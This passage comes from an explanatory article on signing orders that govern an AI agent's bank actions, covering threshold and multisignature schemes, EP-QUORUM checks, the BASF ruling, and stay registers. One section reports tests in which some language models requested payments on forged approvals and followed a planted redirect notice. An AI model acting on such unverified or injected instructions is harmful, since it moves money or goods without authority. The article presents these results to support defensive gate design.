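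MuSig2, which Jonas Nick, Tim Ruffing and Yannick Seurin published in 2020, prevents this by multiplying each key by a coefficient aᵢ, a hash of that key and the full list of keys. The group key is P = Σ aᵢPᵢ. In the first round, each signer sends commitments to two nonces, which are the nonces multiplied by G. In the second, each computes

zᵢ = rᵢ + c·aᵢ·sᵢ

where rᵢ combines that signer's two nonces. The sum of these parts is an ordinary Schnorr signature under the group key. Everyone whose key went into P has to take part, so to accept any three of five members, the gate must compute a different group key for each set of signers. It therefore learns who signed.

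BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, need no rounds at all. Each member turns the order into a curve point H(m) and multiplies it by the private key, giving σᵢ = sᵢH(m). Anyone can add these signatures up later. The gate adds up the signers' public keys and checks

pair(G, σ) = pair(ΣPᵢ, H(m))

The function "pair" takes two points, and multiplying either one by a given number has the same effect on the result. To prevent C's false-key attack, the body requires each member to prove at registration that they hold the private key.

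A multisignature offers a small body almost no advantage over separate signatures. With either multisignature scheme, the gate still needs a roster and a list of who signed, and the commission would save only a few hundred bytes and a fraction of a millisecond. With MuSig2, it would also have to coordinate two rounds of messages.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's method

A threshold signature starts with a single private key split into several parts. In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two.

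Suppose that the commission's key is 7 and any three members should be able to recover it. A real key is a number with more than seventy digits, but arithmetic modulo 17 shows the method. Someone chooses a polynomial that has the key as its constant term and two random coefficients:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + x² (mod 17)

Members A to E receive the values at x = 1 to 5 as their key shares:

| Member | x | f(x) | Share modulo 17 |
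|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 25 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 35 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 47 | 13 |

The key is f(0). To find it, the members multiply each share by a coefficient that depends only on which members take part:

λᵢ = the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other participants j

For A, B and C, the coefficients are:

- λ₁ = (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3
- λ₂ = (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3
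- λ₃ = (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

Together they recover 3 × 11 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17. C, D and E would use the coefficients 10, −15 and 6 and get 80 − 15 + 78 = 143, which is also 7 modulo 17.

Two members can't learn anything about the key by combining their shares. A and B know their own shares, 11 and 0, so they can work out that the key equals C's share plus 16, modulo 17. But C's share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different key, so all 17 keys remain equally likely however much computing power A and B have.

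Shamir's method alone is a poor way to sign orders. To use the key, three members have to reassemble it on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the key and sign alone from then on. The person who chose the polynomial also knows the key.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

In distributed key generation, the members create the shares together, and no machine ever holds the whole key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, include such protocols in their call for designs. For the five-member commission, a typical protocol works as follows:

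1. Each member chooses a random polynomial of degree two.
2. Each member privately sends every colleague the value of that polynomial at the colleague's number, and publishes each coefficient multiplied by G. Recipients use the published points to check the values they received.
3. Each member adds up the five values, including one from the member's own polynomial. The sum is that member's key share.

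The shares lie on the sum of the five polynomials, and the key is the sum of their constant terms. If those constants are 2, 5, 11, 9 and 14, they add up to 41, so the key is again 7 modulo 17. Of the five constants, A knows only the 2. Anyone can calculate the public key by adding up the published points for the constants.

A member who sees the others' contributions before choosing their own could influence the key. Porechna's design, which uses a similar setup, therefore requires contributors to commit to their random choices before anyone reveals anything.

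The alternative is a trusted dealer, who generates the key, hands out the shares and promises to delete everything. During setup, the dealer has the same power as a clerk with the office key, and nobody can later prove that the dealer deleted everything.

### Signing in two rounds with FROST

FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, lets members sign with their shares without rebuilding the key. Its specification, RFC 9591 (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), leaves key generation open, except for an appendix on the trusted dealer. A coordinator, which can be the secretary's computer, passes messages between the signers and learns no secrets.

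In the first round, the device of each participating member i picks two random nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator the points dᵢG and eᵢG.

In the second round, the coordinator sends every participant the order m and the list L of all these points. Each device then computes:

ρᵢ = H(P, m, L, i)

R = Σ (dᵢG + ρᵢ·eᵢG)

c = H(R, P, m)

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

Here sᵢ is the member's key share and λᵢ is the coefficient from Shamir's method. H stands for several distinct hash functions in the specification. The coordinator adds the parts to get z and publishes (R, z).

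In the small example, let c be 5 and let the nonce terms dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ be 10 for A, 15 for B and 4 for C. The members compute:

- z₁ = 10 + 3 × 11 × 5 = 175, which is 5 modulo 17
- z₂ = 15 − 3 × 0 × 5 = 15
- z₃ = 4 + 1 × 8 × 5 = 44, which is 10 modulo 17

The total is 30, or 13 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 7 and the combined nonce 10 + 15 + 4 = 29 would have computed 29 + 5 × 7 = 64, which is also 13 modulo 17. The results match because the terms λᵢ·sᵢ add up to the key, although nobody computes that sum separately. The random nonce terms hide each member's share from the coordinator.

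The factor ρᵢ ties each member's nonces to one order and one list of signers. Without it, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the answers into a signature on an order that nobody approved.

The joint signature looks like any other Schnorr signature, and with the right settings, standard Ed25519 software accepts it. It doesn't show whether A, B and C signed or C, D and E did. The coordinator could log who took part, but the gate would have to rely on that log being accurate.

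An attacker who controls the coordinator and two of the five members cannot forge a signature, but can easily stop the members from producing one. If C takes part in the first round and then goes offline, the attempt fails and A and B have to start again with D or E. The coordinator can check each zᵢ to find out who sent a wrong value. A wrapper protocol called ROAST keeps a few unreliable signers from blocking the rest.

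If a device uses the same pair of nonces for more than one signature, another participant may be able to calculate the device's key share. Restoring a phone from a backup between the two rounds could cause this reuse. The devices can run the first round before the text of the order exists, which is why Bellare, Crites and colleagues class FROST, like BLS, as a non-interactive scheme. But a device that prepares nonces in advance must store them safely and delete each pair after use.

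BLS also has a threshold version, which doesn't use nonces. Each member multiplies H(m) by their key share, and anyone can combine the results with the same coefficients λᵢ. If the gate can check BLS signatures, this is easier to operate than FROST for members who are rarely online at the same time.

A sound protocol can still be implemented incorrectly. In an audit of the Zcash Foundation's FROST software, NCC Group (2023) found a missing check on the list of participants that could have weakened the protection the threshold provides. Code that verifies and counts ordinary signatures has fewer places for such mistakes.

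### Attackers who choose their targets as they go

Most security proofs for threshold signatures assume that the attacker decides at the start which members to corrupt. But someone attacking a real commission can watch a few orders go through and then bribe whichever members look most useful. Security against this kind of attacker is called adaptive security, and until recently nobody had proved it for FROST.

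*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves that when t + 1 members must sign, FROST is secure against an attacker who adaptively corrupts up to t/2 members, under the same assumptions as the older proofs. On the example commission three members must sign, so t is 2 and the result covers one corrupted member. The older proofs cover two, but only if the attacker picks both in advance. The paper's proof of full adaptive security requires assuming that a newly defined mathematical problem is hard.

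*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) shows that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable for FROST and many similar schemes. It describes a forgery that starts from only the members' public key shares, the points sᵢG. The attacker combines these points into a value R, solves a search problem to find which members to corrupt, and completes the signature with their shares. The attack works if the search problem is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) reports that the search problem is equivalent to a well-studied problem about error-correcting codes. For many group sizes, the problem behind the FROST proof is hard without any assumption.

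Newer designs achieve adaptive security without the new assumption. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-round variant with full adaptive security. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) achieves adaptive security from the basic assumption behind Schnorr signatures, but requires a third round.

A small commission has little reason to worry about this gap. Suppose an attacker could forge an order by choosing, during the attack, which two of the five members to compromise. A second attacker could guess the pair at the start and run the same attack. There are only ten pairs, so the second attacker would succeed a tenth as often. The older proofs rule out any realistic chance of success for the second attacker, so the first can't have one either.

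The argument weakens as the body grows. With thirty members and a threshold of sixteen, the attacker may corrupt fifteen, and there are about 155 million (roughly 2²⁷) ways to choose them. That is a noticeable loss for a scheme designed to withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps of work, but not enough to make forgery practical. Deceiving a few members into signing would be far easier.

### The NIST call for threshold schemes

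RFC 9591 is an informational document, not a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the signature standards for federal agencies, has no standard for threshold signing either. In January 2026 it published Brandão and Peralta's call for researchers to submit designs, open-source code and test results. NIST plans to analyse the submissions publicly and write a report that may recommend further steps. A commission that wants a NIST-approved threshold scheme will probably have to wait years.

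The call covers threshold versions of existing NIST signatures, as well as schemes that NIST has not specified, such as BLS. Threshold versions of NIST signatures must pass the standard verification, so a gate that accepts Ed25519 today would need no new software. Brandão and Peralta require a proof of security against members who actively cheat. They strongly prefer a proof of adaptive security but don't require one. However, they want to exclude designs that an adaptive attacker could trivially break, for instance by corrupting a small committee that the protocol has just named.

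Teams had to send NIST a preview before they could submit a full package. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds in 2026, the last of which ended in October. Forty of them contain a signature scheme. These schemes include FROST, an adaptively secure relative called FaFROST, and a threshold version of BLS. NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines for full packages only after the third round.

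### Threshold signing that resists quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from the public keys of Schnorr, BLS and Ed25519. The threat is less urgent for signatures than for encryption, because an attacker can store an encrypted message now and decrypt it decades later, while an order that expires after fourteen days only has to resist forgery for those fourteen days. But a gate may still be in service when such a computer exists. Porechna notes that an executive order of June 2026 requires important federal systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

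The change is simple for separate signatures. Each member gets a new key for either ML-DSA, which relies on problems about high-dimensional grids called lattices, or SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. NIST standardized both in 2024. The gate can accept both old and new keys while members switch.

Threshold signing is much harder to build for ML-DSA than for Schnorr. A Schnorr signature is a sum, so the members' parts can be added together. An ML-DSA signer has to discard any attempt in which certain numbers are too large, because publishing that attempt could reveal the key. The members of a threshold scheme would have to apply this test jointly without showing each other their parts. Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, three of the previews on NIST's list, propose ways to do this, and two of them report patents or pending patents. Brandão and Peralta point out that some threshold protocols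 also slow down as the number of possible quorums grows. A commission where any three of five members can sign has ten minimal quorums, while a thirty-member body that needs sixteen signers has about 145 million.

Hash-based signatures are even harder, because hash functions scramble their input, so the members' partial results can't be added together. Porechna cites a result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that rules out any threshold protocol that treats the hash function as a black box. The members would have to compute the function's inner steps jointly, which is too inefficient to be practical. An alternative requires a trusted setup and a large amount of stored data. NIST's list nonetheless includes two hash-based threshold proposals, Haystack and TALH.

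Porechna, who works at the company EternaX Labs, proposes to leave the signature alone and put the threshold somewhere else. Each member signs the order with an ordinary key, which can be quantum-resistant. The members also produce a joint "seal" from shared secrets. During the setup, they create a stock of single-use slots, each with two secret numbers k₁ and k₂ that they share by Shamir's method. For a given order, x is a hash of the order and the slot, and the seal is

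σ = k₁·x + k₂

Each approving member computes the same expression from shares of k₁ and k₂. The results are shares of the seal σ, so enough of them determine it. The gate checks the signatures, compares the members' shares with commitments from the setup, reconstructs the seal and marks the slot as used.

A thief with three members' signing keys would get past a gate that only counts signatures. Under Porechna's design, the thief would also need those members' shares. Approving something on a slot reveals a member's shares for that slot, so the thief would not have to steal them if the three members had already approved something on a slot that is still unused.

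The added protection depends on where members keep their secrets. If A's phone stores both the signing key and the shares, one theft yields both. The gate also needs custom software, the members must replenish the slots, and the security proof covers only attackers who choose their targets in advance. Porechna has published only a demonstration program. The design may be worth the trouble for a custodian of large funds, but the commission could get much of the benefit by keeping signing keys in hardware that thieves cannot easily copy.

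### Enough shares do not mean enough people

Schrock warns against reading a valid three-of-five threshold signature as proof that three members approved the order. Reconstructing a secret from its shares proves only that someone combined enough shares, and a FROST signature proves only that enough shares took part in a computation. One technician might administer the computers that hold all five shares, or the members' devices might automatically answer every request from the coordinator.

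Separate signatures have part of the same weakness, since an aide with three members' phones can produce three of them. But unlike a threshold signature, each one identifies a particular member whom a court can question about it.

The commission could close this gap by making each device display the order, require the member's fingerprint and record a signed approval before it contributes its part of the signature. But the commission would then have collected separate signatures anyway, and the threshold signature would only mean that the gate doesn't have to check them.

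### The choice for a body of 3 to 30 members

The options differ mainly in what the gate learns and how much the members have to coordinate:

| | Office key | Separate signatures | MuSig2 | BLS multisignature | FROST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate learns who signed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public key survives a change of members | Yes | No, the roster changes | No, the roster changes | No, the roster changes | Yes, with new shares |
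| Voting rules | Any, if the clerk is honest | Any rule the gate can check | As for separate signatures | As for separate signatures | A fixed k of n; others need extra shares or keys |
| Contact between signers | None | None | Two rounds | None | Joint key setup, then two rounds |
| Maturity | Standard tools | Standard tools | In use for Bitcoin | In use for Ethereum | Published specification; NIST review has begun |
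| Quantum-resistant version | Standardized | Standardized | Research | Research | Research |
| Main cost | Trust in one person or device | Keeping the roster up to date | Coordination | Less common software | Key setup, coordination and audits |

Voting rules are harder to build into a shared key than they first appear. Shares can be weighted. Under the UN Security Council's written rule, each permanent member would hold seven shares and each elected member one. Shares can also enforce some conditions on who signs. When the Federal Election Commission had one Republican and two Democrats, the designer could have split a key into two numbers that add up to it, then given one to the Republican and the other to each Democrat, to require a signer from each party.

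The polynomial used to split a shared key also fixes the threshold. If a vacancy lowers the quorum from three to two, the members need new shares, whereas a gate that counts separate signatures needs only one number changed. A body that requires four signatures to start a system and two to stop it would need two shared keys, with each member holding a share of each. No signature scheme solves the problem of requiring a majority of those voting, but a gate that receives separate signatures can at least read an attendance list in each ballot.

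A threshold signature alone also protects no better against theft than separate signatures do. To forge an order from a three-of-five commission, an attacker must steal three key shares if the commission uses a threshold signature, or three private keys if its members sign separately.

Threshold signatures are most useful when the gates that check them are hard to update. A satellite or a weapon might have a single public key fixed in its hardware, a payment network might accept only one signature per instruction, and hundreds of agencies might run their own gates. If members signed separately, every gate would need a new roster whenever a member left, and whoever distributed the roster could add false names. A shared key avoids these updates because the members can issue new shares for the same public key, a process called resharing.

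In a dispute like the one over the Inter-American Foundation's board, someone with access to the roster could replace all nine signers by editing it. With a shared key, the same person would have to obtain enough shares or replace the public key in the gate. This adds protection only if the public key is harder to replace than the roster. Separate signatures can offer similar protection if the gate accepts a new roster only when enough of the old members have signed it. A shared key then has an advantage only for gates that cannot store a new roster.

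Secrecy is the other good reason to choose a threshold scheme. If judges face reprisals for their votes, a court may not want the gate's operator to know which of them signed. The operator could keep separate signatures confidential, but a hacker or a hostile government might obtain its records. FROST hides the signers' identities from the operator, although the coordinator still learns them. Some schemes hide the signers from the public but let an auditor identify them.

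None of this applies to the example commission. Its gate is ordinary software that can store five public keys and accept updates, and D wants the dissent on the record. A, B and C should therefore each put a separate signature on the order suspending payments from account 4417. If the bank's system accepts only one signature, a hardware module can check the three signatures and then sign with an office key. The commission would need FROST only if it did not trust any single device with that key.

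## Writing the order and checking it before the AI acts

If A, B and C sign separately, the gate can verify that three members approved the same text, but it can enforce that text on the AI system only if the wording is exact. "Suspend payments from account 4417 for fourteen days" doesn't specify which bank holds the account, when the fourteen days begin, or whether the AI system may use the order again after the commission has lifted the suspension.

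### What the members sign

In *AuthGuard-R*, a robot's operator signs a structured record instead of a sentence. The sentence stays on file as an explanation for people, but the robot's permissions come only from fields with fixed meanings, such as which robot may act, what it may carry and until when. The commission's order could take the same form:

| Field | Value | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
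| Case | 2026-183 | Using signatures from one case in another |
| Addressee | Payment agent at North Bank | A different AI system acting on the order |
| Action | Suspend outgoing payments | Closing the account or seizing the balance |
| Object | Account 4417 | Freezing account 4471 |
| Limits | Incoming payments continue; wages are not exempt | The AI system inventing its own exceptions |
| Start | 7 December 2026, 12:00 UTC | Freezing the account too early |
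| End | 21 December 2026, 12:00 UTC | A suspension that never lapses |
| Act by | 7 December 2026, 18:00 UTC | Someone holding the order back for a week |
| One-time number | 128 random bits | Using the order twice |
| Roster and voting rule | Hashes of the current versions | Counting signatures under an outdated list |
| Reasons | Hash of the full decision | Staff changing the reasons after the vote |
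| If status is unknown | Do not start; if already started, continue for up to 24 hours and call the duty officer | The AI system improvising during an outage |

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) uses many of the same fields for an AI agent's proposed release of a $2.4 million wire transfer. EP-QUORUM builds on this earlier draft.

The gate, or another party it trusts, should choose the one-time number and put the same number in every member's copy. Suppose A and B sign on Monday, but the attempt fails because nobody joins them. On Thursday the commission tries again with identical wording. A has changed sides, but C now signs. Without the number, a clerk could combine Monday's signatures from A and B with Thursday's from C and present three valid approvals, although the three never agreed at the same time. With a new number for each attempt, Monday's and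 Thursday's signatures cover different texts, so the gate rejects the mixture.

The gate also records each number it has accepted. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) pairs this record with an age limit in its design for letting people restart a halted AI agent. The age limit rejects old approvals, and the unique number stops anyone from reusing a recent one. For the commission, the "act by" time serves as the age limit, so the gate can delete a number once that time has passed.

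A bank with two gates needs one shared list of used numbers. If each gate kept its own list, each would accept the same order once. That does no harm if the order suspends an account, but if it is a payment order, the bank would pay twice.

Two computers can write the same record with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, which changes the hash. Schrock and Fernandez both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published rule that sorts the fields, removes unnecessary spaces and writes every number in one way. Every member's device and the gate then compute the same hash.

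If the commission publishes its orders, it may want to hide the account number. Schrock allows a sensitive value to be replaced with a salted hash, which is a hash of the value combined with a random string that the bank also holds. Without the random string, anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers and see which one matches.

### Why the members must adopt the final text

Staff often finish the wording of a decision after the members have voted. The Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994) shows how this can lead a court to annul the decision.

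The members of the European Commission decide together as a college. On 21 December 1988 they found that producers of the plastic PVC had met regularly to set target prices and quotas, and imposed fines. The delay and the typography of the document they received made the producers suspect that someone had altered it. A lower court ordered the Commission to produce the original. The court found a new paragraph in the reasons, and a reference to one company's parent group had disappeared from the operative part, which contains the orders. People who were not Commissioners had made these changes after the vote.

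The college had also adopted the decision only in English, French and German. It left the Dutch and Italian versions to the competition commissioner, Peter Sutherland, whose term ended on 5 January 1989. No text was ready to send before 16 January.

The Court of Justice held that the college itself must adopt both the operative part of a decision and the reasons, because the wording expresses the college's intention. After that, staff may correct only spelling and grammar. The Court rejected the European Commission's argument that the college could settle what it wanted to do and leave the drafting to others. It annulled the decision on the narrower ground that the President and the Executive Secretary had never signed the adopted text to authenticate it, though the institution's own rules required it. The European Commission had called this signature an archival formality, but the Court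 held that it allowed anyone to check that the companies had received the text the college adopted.

Six weeks later the college issued a new decision against the PVC producers, this time with authentic texts in all five languages. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1994* (1994) came more than five years after the first decision.

If every Commissioner had signed a hash of the final text, a gate would have rejected the altered version. Such a gate is stricter than the Court's rule, because it would also reject a text in which only a comma had been corrected. Staff therefore have to proofread the text before the members sign. A body that works in several languages should put a hash of each binding version in the record.

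The ruling binds EU institutions, and other legal systems may give staff more freedom. Even in the EU, the Commission's current rules of procedure let the college approve certain one-off measures in principle and empower one member to finalise the text, in agreement with the President (European Commission, 2024). A gate could accept that member's signature together with a signed copy of the empowerment. However, the Court ruled out delegation for decisions that find a breach of competition law. The example commission's order is short enough for its members to read and sign the final text themselves, so they have little reason to delegate.

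### Walking the order through EP-QUORUM

Schrock's proposal, EP-QUORUM, sets out the signature checks in full. The version of 6 September 2026 is still an individual draft from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed it. The company has written verifiers in three programming languages and requires them to agree on a shared set of test cases. Their agreement is weak evidence that the design is right, because one team wrote all three.

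Suppose that A, B and C sign the order between 10:02 and 10:09 on 7 December. The gate first gets the roster and voting rule from a source it trusts and compares them with the hashes in the order. It must not accept a roster from whoever submits the signatures, who could list three accomplices. It then makes these checks:

1. **Signatures.** All three must be valid, and each device must have confirmed its user, for example by fingerprint. One invalid signature fails the whole set.
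2. **Action.** All three must cover the hash of this order. If B signed a draft with a ten-day suspension, the set fails.
3. **Role.** The roster must list each signer in the role under which they signed. A genuine signature from the commission's lawyer fails this check.
4. **People.** The signers must be three different people, none of whom initiated the action.
5. **Keys.** They must have used three different keys.
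6. **Count.** There must be at least three signers.
7. **Order.** If the rule requires a sequence, the signers must follow it.
8. **Time.** By default, every signature must carry a time within 900 seconds of the first.

The commission's order passes, with seven minutes between the first signature and the last. If any check had failed, or the gate had received something it could not interpret, the action would have stayed blocked.

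Besides checking that the approvals are valid, the gate must confirm that the order is addressed to this AI system, that the "act by" time has not passed, that the one-time number is unused and that no court has stopped the order. When the AI system asks the bank to suspend a particular account, the gate compares each field of that request with the record.

The commission's members can sign in any sequence, but some bodies require a fixed one. The European Commission, for example, needs a positive opinion from its Legal Service before it circulates a draft for written approval. Timestamps are poor evidence of the sequence because a dishonest organiser can backdate them. EP-QUORUM therefore offers a stronger mode in which each person also signs a hash of the previous person's completed signature. Earlier versions of the EP-QUORUM draft used a hash of the text that the previous person was going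 to sign, so an organiser could prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. The repaired version proves that each person's signature existed before the next person signed, but not that the next person looked at it.

### Where EP-QUORUM fits public bodies badly

EP-QUORUM's default window of 900 seconds (15 minutes) is far too short for a body that circulates drafts. Members of the European Commission have at least five working days to consider a draft in an ordinary written procedure, and usually at least three in an expedited one.

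The operator of a gate can set a longer window. Schrock prefers a short one because it gives an attacker who already has two of the three approvals less time to steal or coerce the third. A commission that needs a week to consult its members has to accept more of that risk, but can reduce it by having all the members sign on the last day.

Drafts can also change while they circulate. The responsible member of the European Commission may amend a text halfway through the written procedure. If A signs on Monday and the text changes on Wednesday, A's signature no longer matches the order and A must sign again. This follows from *BASF*, since A never adopted the amended text.

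The written procedure is harder to handle because an act is adopted when the time limit expires, provided it meets the formal and substantive conditions. Members who agree need do nothing, while any member who objects can ask the Secretary-General to suspend the procedure. EP-QUORUM has no way to count silence as approval. The Secretary-General could sign a certificate that the deadline passed without a suspension, but the gate would then depend on one official, as it does when a clerk holds the office key. The Legal Service's opinion may also be tacit, in which case the next person's signature has nothing to refer to.

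The rule that excludes the initiator comes from business, where an employee who requests a payment should not approve it. But a commissioner who moves an order normally votes on it too. If the software recorded that commissioner as the initiator, the commission would lose their vote, so the software should record the AI system or the staff member who prepared the request.

EP-QUORUM can require signatures from a fixed number of members, such as any three of five, but it cannot require a majority of those voting or a signer from each party.

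Rejecting the whole set for one bad signature is also stricter than necessary. If A, B and C have signed correctly, a corrupted fourth signature from E doesn't undo their approval, and a gate could safely ignore it. Schrock reduces the problem by having the collecting server reject invalid signatures as they arrive. But if the server lets one through, a single faulty device could hold up a lawful order until someone removes the bad signature.

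### Why the check belongs outside the model

An AI model could read the order and the list of signatures and decide for itself whether to act. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how four language models make this kind of decision. In one simulated task, the model receives a message that someone has approved a $100 expense claim, but it cannot see the official record, which may contradict the message. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. If it requests the payment, ordinary software checks the proof of approval before releasing any money.

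Each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof invalid:

| Model | Requested the action | Gate allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column shows zeros because the researchers built the gate to reject invalid proofs. The request rates are more informative. With direct access to the payment tool, two models would have carried out more than half of the unauthorized actions. GPT-5.4 did far better but still made two requests in 240 (0.8%).

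Details that should not matter also affected the models. In a separate test without a payment tool, Nemotron chose the protected action in 50% of cases when a false claim carried no signature, and in 83.3% when the researchers added official-looking metadata that conferred no authority. Llama acted on 98.3% of the unsigned false claims.

A model reading a description of a signature cannot tell whether the underlying numbers are wrong. It could run verification software, but it would still choose whether to obey the result, and a gate removes that choice. After a gate had refused 257 requests, Zhu and colleagues showed the models the official record, and the models chose a safe next step every time. This is weak evidence of good judgment, since the record gave them the answer, but it suggests that a gate should return a reason and the current facts when it refuses a request.

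The gate must also check what the AI system does with a genuine order. *AuthGuard-R* describes a hospital robot with signed instructions to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, it reads a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. Going there would be physically safe, and a model might take the notice for an update. The gate would refuse because the signed record names a different destination. In 240 trials of similar attacks, two language models followed the false instruction 109 times, and *AuthGuard-R* blocked all 109 resulting actions. In the commission's case, the gate should likewise block any action based on an email telling the AI system that account 4471 is "also covered".

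The signatures protect nothing if the AI system holds a password that bypasses the gate. Schrock considers the arrangement strongest when the system that performs the action also does the checking. At the bank, that would be the payment system.

A gate can prevent the AI system from exceeding an order, but it can't make the system carry one out. If the commission orders a suspension at noon and the AI system does nothing, the money can leave the account without any check failing. The gate should therefore alert a person if it receives a valid order but no matching request by a set time.

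### Power, truth and meaning

Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when signers are dishonest. With one compromised signer under a two-of-three rule, no valid proof of a false claim was possible and no false action went through. With two, the proof was valid and the action went through every time. The gate could not have prevented this, since it had no independent way to check the claim. These figures come from 80 tasks with Llama alone. The researchers had admitted only models that behaved as expected in a trial run, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often other models would act the same way.

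Valid signatures also don't prove that the commission had the power to give the order, but software can enforce some legal limits. If a statute lets the commission suspend accounts at licensed banks for up to thirty days, the gate can reject an order for sixty days or for an unlicensed bank. It cannot decide whether the commission had sufficient grounds or gave the account holder a fair hearing.

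In *BASF*, the Court of Justice held that acts of EU institutions take effect, even if they are irregular, until a court annuls them or the institution withdraws them. The only exception is for defects so obviously grave that the legal order cannot tolerate them. The lower court had treated the PVC decision as such a case, and the Court of Justice reversed it on that point. An AI system that refused every order with a suspected defect would be doing the courts' work, with a much lower bar for refusal. But some orders are plainly unlawful, and other legal systems treat some defective acts as void from the start, as a US court did with Marocco's acts. The AI system should therefore be able to pause a suspicious order and refer it to a person with the authority to refuse it.

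Members can also sign identical words and mean different things. The commission's record shows that wages are not exempt, but not how to treat a card purchase that the bank approved on Sunday and will settle on Tuesday. A may regard it as a past payment and B as a future one. If the AI system chooses between these readings, it gives the order a meaning that the commission may never have adopted.

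The "action" field can refer to a published list of definitions that states exactly which transactions count as outgoing payments, and the gate can reject any term not on the list. No list will cover every case, so the order also needs a default for the rest. For a bank, a sensible default is to hold the disputed transaction for a few hours and ask the commission. Three members can then sign a clarification, which the gate checks like any other order.

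### Stays, reversals and withdrawals

A signature stays valid after the order has lost its force. Suppose the commission suspends payments on Monday, and on Wednesday a court grants a stay, which puts the order on hold while the court hears the account holder's challenge. The court might later reverse the order, or the commission might withdraw it. In each case, the signatures from A, B and C would still pass every mathematical test. Schrock therefore forbids software to describe a record as "currently valid" based on a check made without a network connection.

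The gate needs a register of orders to consult. Each entry would contain the order's hash, its current status, the authority that set that status, and a serial number that rises with every change. The court would sign stays and reversals with its own key, and commission members would sign withdrawals under the commission's voting rule. Whenever the gate queries the register, the register's operator would also sign a statement of the current time and the order's status.

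Without that last signature, an attacker could save Monday's answer, "active", and replay it on Thursday. The gate should accept "active" only if the answer is at most a few minutes old. A stay needs no age limit. If the account holder's lawyer brings the court's signed stay directly to the bank, the gate can act on it even if the register is slow or its operator is hiding the change. The serial number prevents anyone from reusing the stay after the court has lifted it.

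A stay must be as exact as the order it affects. "The order is stayed" could mean that the bank must release payments at once, or only that it must take no further steps. The court's notice should use the same kind of record as the commission's order and state what happens to the account.

How often the gate checks status depends on the action. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company ChainIT, lets low-risk transactions rely on a recently saved status and requires a live query for riskier ones. The commission's suspension lasts two weeks, so one query at the start is not enough. The gate could check immediately before the suspension begins and then every hour, which would limit the delay in responding to a stay to about an hour.

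Some risk of acting on a stayed order always remains, because a court can issue the stay one second after the gate checks. This matters little for a suspension, because the bank can lift it. For an irreversible transfer, the gate could announce the payment, wait a few hours and check again just before sending the money.

If the commission replaces an order that a court has struck down, the new order needs new signatures and a new one-time number, even if its substance is the same. The old signatures cover a text that no longer has any force. The European Commission likewise had to adopt a new decision in 1994.

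### When the status is unavailable

Networks can fail, on their own or because of an attack, so a verifier can't always get the information it needs. Schrock separates three results for a set of approvals. The evidence can satisfy the requirements, the verifier can refuse it because something is wrong, or the result can be "indeterminate" because necessary information is missing or out of date. An indeterminate result never counts as a pass. Separating it from a refusal is useful because a forged signature needs investigation, but if a register is offline, the check can be tried again.

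If the suspension has not started, the commission's gate should keep the order blocked, alert the duty officer and keep checking the order's status until the "act by" time. The officer can telephone the court and the commission and, if the law permits, suspend payments by hand. The account holder may move the money during this delay. For urgent suspensions, the commission could let the gate rely on a status up to an hour old, but the gate might then freeze an account just after a court has forbidden it.

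Losing contact with the register after the suspension starts creates a different problem. If the gate released payments whenever the order's status was unknown, the account holder's friends could cut the connection and empty the account. If it kept the account frozen throughout an outage, a business might be unable to pay its staff days after winning in court. The commission's record therefore keeps the suspension in place for up to 24 hours after contact is lost and brings in the duty officer immediately. If the officer has not confirmed the order's status by the end of that period, the suspension ends. It also ends on 21 December, whether or not the register is back.

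An attacker could try to block the register for a day to trigger that release, so the officer needs a second way to reach the court and the commission. A longer grace period would make the attack harder but would keep an innocent person's account frozen for longer. The members should choose the period when they sign, since they know how much money is at stake and who depends on it.

Other actions need different defaults. If the order required the AI system to pay a seized balance to creditors in daily instalments, the system should stop at the first missing answer, because the bank can send a late instalment the next day but may never recover one it should not have paid.

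## Recording dissents, abstentions and secret votes

Suppose A, B and C vote to suspend payments from account 4417, D votes against and E abstains. The secretary then asks all five to sign the order. D's signature could mean "I agree with this order" or "this is what the commission decided". Only the second would be true, because D voted against it.

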